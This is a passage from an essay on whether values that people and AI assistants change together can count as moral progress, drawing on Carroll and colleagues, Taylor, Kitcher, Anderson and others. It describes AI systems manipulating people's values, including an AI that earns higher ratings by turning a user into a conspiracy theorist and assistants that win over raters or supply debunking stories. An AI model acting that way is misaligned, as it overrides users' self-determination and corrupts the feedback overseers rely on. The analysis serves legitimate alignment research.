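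Even local arguments can undermine too much. Dale and Saad imagine an AI system that learns to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice comes from tribal feeling. The system might then reject the importance of friends and family, which has similar roots. Such reasoning could undermine the valley people's belief that children should visit their parents. It could also undermine an islander's gladness when she sees the widower laughing with his companion, since people probably evolved to respond to laughter long before machines could cause it.

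The test is also less informative if moral truths depend on people's own standpoint, because a cause that changes their attitudes may then change the right answer too. But it can still be useful. Dale and Saad consider the view that moral facts are whatever fully informed reflection would settle on. Being fully informed includes knowing where one's values came from, and people might give up some of their values once they knew this. The daughter might drop her new view if she learned about the sponsorship, and on this account that would be evidence that her view was mistaken.

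The test has a practical use in training. Dale and Saad suggest that when some people's preferences come almost entirely from debunked beliefs, developers might exclude those preferences from the process that chooses an AI system's values. Similarly, a company that discovered the sponsorship could exclude ratings from people Y had influenced, but if nearly everyone used Y, the company would have few raters left.

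An assistant could also misuse the test. Dale and Saad note that a sophisticated AI system could easily generate debunking arguments. It could tell a valley woman that her dislike of deception is only a tribal instinct for catching cheats, or an islander that her love of comfort comes only from advertising. Both stories might be partly true. To apply the test fairly, people would have to examine the origins of the values they want to keep as closely as the origins of those they suspect.

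On the island, people stopped minding deception just as companions went on sale. If the sellers' advertising caused this change, the change fails the test, because the sellers would have advertised whatever the truth about deception was. If people changed their minds because they compared the widower with the nurse's patient, it may pass. The valley people need to ask the same question about the unfaithful husband. His case may have convinced them because it is a good comparison, or they may have already been suspicious of machines and would have accepted any story that made the companions look bad.

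## Whether the change can be defended as an improvement

People who trace their new values to a sponsored assistant have a reason to doubt them. But finding no such cause doesn't show that the new values are better than the old ones. To show that, people have to compare the two. The obvious defence of the change is that they approve of it, whether they judge it by the values they hold now, the values they held before, or the values they held at each step along the way.

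### Three ways to approve of a change

People can easily come to approve of a change in their values, because drifting together with an AI also changes the standards they judge the change by. Waiting before asking them doesn't help much, because the change can last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used short chatbot discussions to make some people's moral judgments stricter and other people's more lenient. Both shifts lasted at least two weeks and grew. By then, each group would presumably have approved of its own shift, although the two had moved in opposite directions.

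Accepting only changes that people would approve of by their earlier values would block drift, but it would also have blocked reforms that almost everyone now welcomes. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes John Newton, a deeply religious slave trader who had no scruples about the trade while he worked in it. He came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it. Under this rule, Newton would have gone on approving of the slave trade.

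The remaining option is to ask people to approve each step as they take it. Suppose the widower's daughter starts at 0 on the earlier scale for professions of love. She accepts any view within 0.1 of her own, rejects any view more than 0.3 away, and is undecided about views in between. Her assistant always argues for a view 0.1 above hers. She accepts 0.1, then 0.2, and after nine steps she is at 0.9. She approved every step, but from the fourth step on, she held views that she would have rejected at the start.

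Moving in the opposite direction also passes this test. At 0.9 she would accept 0.8, and after nine such steps she would be back at 0, again without having refused any of them. If her approval of each step showed improvement, 0 and 0.9 would each be better than the other.

Combining the tests doesn't avoid the problem, because the verdict then depends on the weights. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that someone whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. Suppose the daughter's starting values score the move to 0.9 at −1 and her final values score it at +1. If only those two count, the move fails whenever the starting values get more than half the weight. Pettigrew's proposal is also about how to choose, not which values are better.

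### An AI that can change the values it serves

Developers face a version of this problem when they decide whose approval to train for. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, and they describe earlier attempts to do so as limited. The usual model of AI training scores every action with one fixed reward function, but in their model the function depends on a person's current state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times.

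In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and would score each one at −100. Seeing the first turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each one at +100. If the AI shows him ten, the total is −1,000 by his original values, +1,000 by his final values, and +800 by the values he holds just before seeing each one. An AI that maximizes either of the last two totals will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare the standard way of training chat assistants on human feedback to using final values, because people rate an answer after reading it. An assistant can therefore earn a good rating by winning over the rater.

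Using Bob's original values avoids this if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and will bring him back if he loses interest. Asking him again later may not help, because he will say he wants more of the same. Serving people's original values can also give them lives they hate. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An AI that serves his ambition will make him a poet and keep encouraging him even when he is miserable.

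Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that all of them risk either unwanted influence or too much caution. One uses the values people would have had without the AI, which gives up the chance that AI could help them do better. The most cautious lets the AI act only if, in every state of mind they could reach, the person would rate the result at least as highly as that of doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out everything except doing nothing.

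They also point out that the same mathematics can describe a welcome change. Suppose the AI offered Bob difficult novels, which he disliked at first and then loved. The scores could be the same, but most people would call this an education. The pattern of approval before, during and after a change therefore can't show whether it was an improvement, so people have to look at what changed and why.

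The same difficulty arises in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which describes people who considered fewer factors in later sessions of a study of moral choices. If they had stopped deliberating properly, an AI should follow their earlier choices, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to keep AI from freezing a society's values. Developers would regularly ask new participants a small selection of the original questions, and models of people's preferences would then vote on the AI's decisions. This would keep an AI up to date with its society, but if the loop had changed everyone's values, the new participants would report the changed ones.

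### Changes that people can defend in one direction only

The philosopher Charles Taylor (1989) argues in *Explanation and Practical Reason* that people can sometimes show that a change of view is an improvement without first agreeing on a standard for judging both views. They may be able to explain a move from view X to view Y as an improvement, when nobody could explain the move from Y to X as one with similar plausibility.

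One way to defend a change from X to Y is to show that Y explains difficulties that X's own supporters had noticed. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something keeps moving it, and they struggled to say what pushes a cannonball after it leaves the cannon. Theories of inertia removed the puzzle by treating continued motion as needing no explanation, and they also explained why the Aristotelians had been stuck. Y may also succeed in a way that X's supporters can't explain, as when modern science gave people far more control over nature than the older science allowed for.

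Taylor's most radical argument is that a change of view can itself remove an error, such as a contradiction, a confusion or the neglect of something relevant. He describes a boy called Pete, who screams at his parents and is arrogant toward his younger siblings. Pete has a confused feeling that his family owes him more because he is the eldest. Once he recognizes what the feeling amounts to, he can't believe that they owe him more, and he starts to behave better. Because he knows how the change came about, Pete is confident that he has grown.

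Taylor claims only that Y is better than X, and some third view may be better than both. This limited claim suits the loop, since nobody knows what the best end point would be. His approach would also catch the crudest form of joint drift. If people came to emphasize cost in old patients' care only because assistants kept mentioning it first, nobody could name an error that the change had corrected. The daughter's nine steps also fail his test, unless she can make a stronger case for taking them than for reversing them.

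Drift is harder to detect when a society can plausibly explain the change in its values as an improvement. The islanders can say that they used to confuse deception with harm, and that thinking about the nurse's patient corrected this. The valley people can say the same about confusing feeling loved with being loved, which they stopped doing after thinking about the unfaithful husband. Both groups can feel as sure as Pete does, and an assistant could have supplied either explanation.

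Both societies resolved a conflict among their initial judgments, so by Taylor's standard both may have improved. But this assumes the conflict was a mistake, and Queloz's doubts about whether truths about value fit together apply here too.

Taylor's approach doesn't settle which society is right, because each can describe a move from the other's view to its own as a gain. But he also says that this kind of argument is meant for people who hold the old view. Pete could no longer hold his belief once he saw it clearly. The valley people can state their objection to deception openly and still hold it, so the islanders haven't shown that it rests on a confusion. A society that uses Taylor's test should therefore try its account of the change on people who still hold the old values, which it can't do if the loop has left no such people.

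In *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that all the evidence from such transitions is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism. A relativist could say that people see the move to Y as a gain because they now judge by Y's standards. This explanation is less convincing for the cannonball, which had puzzled the Aristotelians themselves, but it fits the islanders well.

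### Solving problems and hearing from those affected

Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), measures progress by the problems people overcome, not by how close they are to a final goal. He thinks ethics began as a kind of social technology in small groups, because their members often failed to respond to one another's needs. In his view, a change is progress if it makes ethics better at correcting such failures.

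Both societies can claim to have solved a problem, because the widower was lonely and now has either a loving companion or children with paid leave to visit. A drifted society could also claim success because its people had stopped seeing the problem, for example by deciding that loneliness didn't matter. Kitcher can reply that a man who lies awake every night because he is lonely still has a problem, whatever people say about it. But people have to decide which needs count. The islanders think the widower's need is met when he feels loved, and the valley people think he still needs someone to love him.

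In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher gives a larger role to discussion. He asks what people would agree on if everyone affected took part, was well informed and tried to understand the others' points of view. He also worries about people who have learned to accept their own subordination. If people and AI drift together, this worry applies to everyone in the discussion, because the same AI assistants may have shaped what they all want.

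In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Elizabeth Anderson (2014) defends the pragmatist idea that people can improve moral principles by living by them and seeing what happens. She argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral bias if everyone affected can help design and interpret them. Her main case is the aftermath of slavery, when Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labour. Freed people's disputes over the terms did much to shape how their societies understood freedom.

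Anderson's condition separates the two societies a little. Lonely people in the valley can complain that the ban on affection deprives them of comfort. But an islander who believes that his companion loves him can't complain about the deception, because he doesn't know about it, and telling him would end it. The islanders could ask people, before they get a companion, whether they would want to know the truth. If most said no, the islanders would have a much better case. But if people had learned from assistants to put comfort first, their answers would be weaker evidence, even if everyone agreed.

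In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell focus on the kind of moral progress in which people extend concern to those they had excluded. They argue that people do this more readily when they are safe, and become less inclusive when disease, scarcity or conflict with other groups threatens them. Their argument gives a reason to be suspicious when a frightened society stops caring about outsiders. It is less helpful for the island and the valley, which both care about the widower but disagree about what he needs.

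A drifted society could also pass a test of inclusiveness by including too much. Suppose the companies that sell companions persuaded the islanders that companions have feelings, and families began to put the companions' interests ahead of their parents'. The islanders would have extended their concern, but this would be progress only if companions really had interests.

### The abolition of slavery

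The British campaign against slavery is a good case for these tests. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how, within a few years, Britain was full of antislavery pamphlets, poems and sermons, local groups were sending petitions to Parliament, and people of different classes and religions were boycotting slave-grown sugar. A conservative backlash to the French Revolution halted the campaign for a time, but activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people revived it. Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

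Judging the change by the values people held before it gives the wrong answer, as Newton's case shows. Judging it by their later values gives the right answer, but almost any change that lasted would pass that test. Requiring approval at each step would also have allowed a gradual return to slavery.

Taylor's approach does better. He notes that people who defend atrocities usually accept the rule against killing but make excuses for breaking it, for example that their victims aren't really human or are a mortal danger. Opponents of equality for women likewise had to argue that women were weaker or less able, and experience proved many of these claims wrong. Defenders of slavery needed similar excuses, and abolitionists could explain why people who profited from slavery would find these excuses convincing. Someone who went from opposing slavery to defending it would have to start ignoring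 what enslaved people said about their own lives, and could hardly call that correcting an error.

Abolition also does well by Kitcher's and Anderson's standards. Enslaved people objected to slavery and resisted it long before most British people took notice, and abolition addressed their complaint. A society whose values have drifted might instead persuade people to stop complaining without fixing the problem. To tell the two cases apart, reviewers could ask whether people had the complaint before the change, and whether they dropped it because their situation improved.

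An improvement can also depend on luck. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown argues that nobody had sustained a successful moral campaign against slavery before the British movement. If abolition had been inevitable, he would expect several such movements to have arisen independently. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown links the movement's start in the late 1780s to the American Revolution and its aftermath. If he is right, abolition could easily not have happened when it did, but it was still an improvement. So path dependence alone doesn't show that the loop has led people to the wrong values.

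However, abolition is weaker evidence for these tests than it seems, because it is a good test case only if people already approve of it. A theory of moral progress that counts abolition as progress agrees with present values on that point, but a society whose values had drifted would pick different examples. Schoolchildren on the island might learn that their grandparents stopped telling cruel truths to lonely people, and later reject any theory that didn't count this as progress.

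### Conditions on how values change

Another approach is to judge how people acquired their values instead of the values themselves. Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann, who asks what makes a change of values legitimate. She emphasizes people's ability to determine their own values. AI can undermine that ability by changing people's values for them or by preventing changes they would have made themselves.

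Ammann is particularly concerned about values that people have turned into scores. Grades make it easy to compare students, but they draw attention away from wisdom and curiosity, and people may become less able to notice what the grades leave out. The islanders could have the same problem if they judged companions by how loved residents say they feel. Assistants might raise the score every year while fewer people thought to ask whether anyone visited the residents.

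Her condition concerns what people are able to do, not whether they feel free, so a drifted society can't meet it just by feeling content. But its members could still be wrong about their abilities. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the possibility that users will regard covert influence that bypasses their reason as legitimate persuasion. It argues that what counts as manipulation doesn't depend entirely on what people think. *Who's in Charge?* relies on a similar idea when it asks whether an AI has changed someone's judgments in ways that don't reflect her "authentic values", though it may be unclear which values are authentic after she has used an assistant for ten years.

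Researchers could test people's control over their values more directly. After the daughter's fourth step, they could show her how much her view had changed, tell her that she would originally have rejected her present view, and give her the best arguments for returning to her original one. If people in her position hardly ever went back, however good the arguments, they probably had little control over how their values changed.

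In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend Carroll and colleagues' model. They would let an AI pursue a person's wellbeing only within five limits on how it may change her. The table's last column covers whether joint drift could stay within each limit.

| Limit | What it requires | Could joint drift satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values don't conflict too much | Yes, if her values drift into agreement with one another |
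| Reflective endorsement | She has few regrets when she judges the whole process by her final preferences | Yes, because drift changes those preferences too |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | Only if the drift is small enough |
| Epistemic integrity | Her factual errors are not expected to grow | Yes, if only her values drift |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The AI keeps her options open when her preferences are uncertain | Yes, once her preferences look settled |

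Bounded influence is the limit most likely to stop the daughter's nine steps. Kanwal and Tran want to cap the size of each shift and set a budget for total influence. A cap that allowed shifts of 0.1 would not stop her by itself. The budget limits the sum of her distances from the baseline at each step. If she would otherwise have stayed at 0, these distances run from 0.1 to 0.9 and add up to 4.5, so any budget below 4.5 would stop her before the end.

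The formula for the cap is stricter than its description. It limits her distance from the baseline at any time, rather than the size of each shift, so a cap of 0.1 would stop her after the first step. The budget also penalizes changes that last. Moving by only 0.05 and staying there would use up a budget of 4.5 in 90 steps, while a shift of 0.9 that lasted four steps would use only 3.6.

Both limits apply whether or not the change is an improvement. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people's existing values are harmful, such as when they support discrimination. British views on slavery in 1780 needed to change a great deal, and a tight budget would have prevented that.

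Empowerment under uncertainty protects people least in a joint equilibrium, where they might need it most. Under this principle, an AI should keep a person's options open if her preferences are uncertain, conflicted or unstable. In a joint equilibrium her preferences would look clear, consistent and stable, so the AI would have little reason to keep her options open.

### Keeping the power to reverse course

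A society that isn't sure its new values are better can at least keep the ability to return to its old ones. On the island, besides the right to vote again, this would require care homes to keep arranging visits and companies to keep some assistants they hadn't trained on recent feedback. The islanders would also need people who still believed the old view and could argue for it.

The valley people could lift their ban on affectionate companions in a day. The islanders' change would be harder to undo, because making thousands of companions stop saying "I love you" would distress the people who depend on them. This is a reason for the islanders to start with a few care homes and a fixed end date. In either society, reversing the change wouldn't make up for the years people had already spent lonely or deceived.

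Being able to go back is more useful when people are more likely to notice a mistake. Suppose the islanders' new view has a 30% chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, they have a 50% chance of finding out within ten years. If they reverse course when they find out, and never reverse a correct view, the chance that they are still wrong after ten years is 15%. If the loop has removed most outside input, they might have only a 10% chance of finding out, and the chance that they are still wrong after ten years would be 27%. Being able to go back doesn't change the 30% chance that they are wrong today.

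Being open to revision therefore doesn't show that a society's present values are right. Even if the islanders and the valley people both invited critics, reviewed their rules every year and kept every option open, they would still disagree about the widower. If a society could go back but chooses not to, that is some evidence for its new values, but only if people would probably have gone back had those values been mistaken. In a joint equilibrium, people may not want to go back, whether their values are good or bad.
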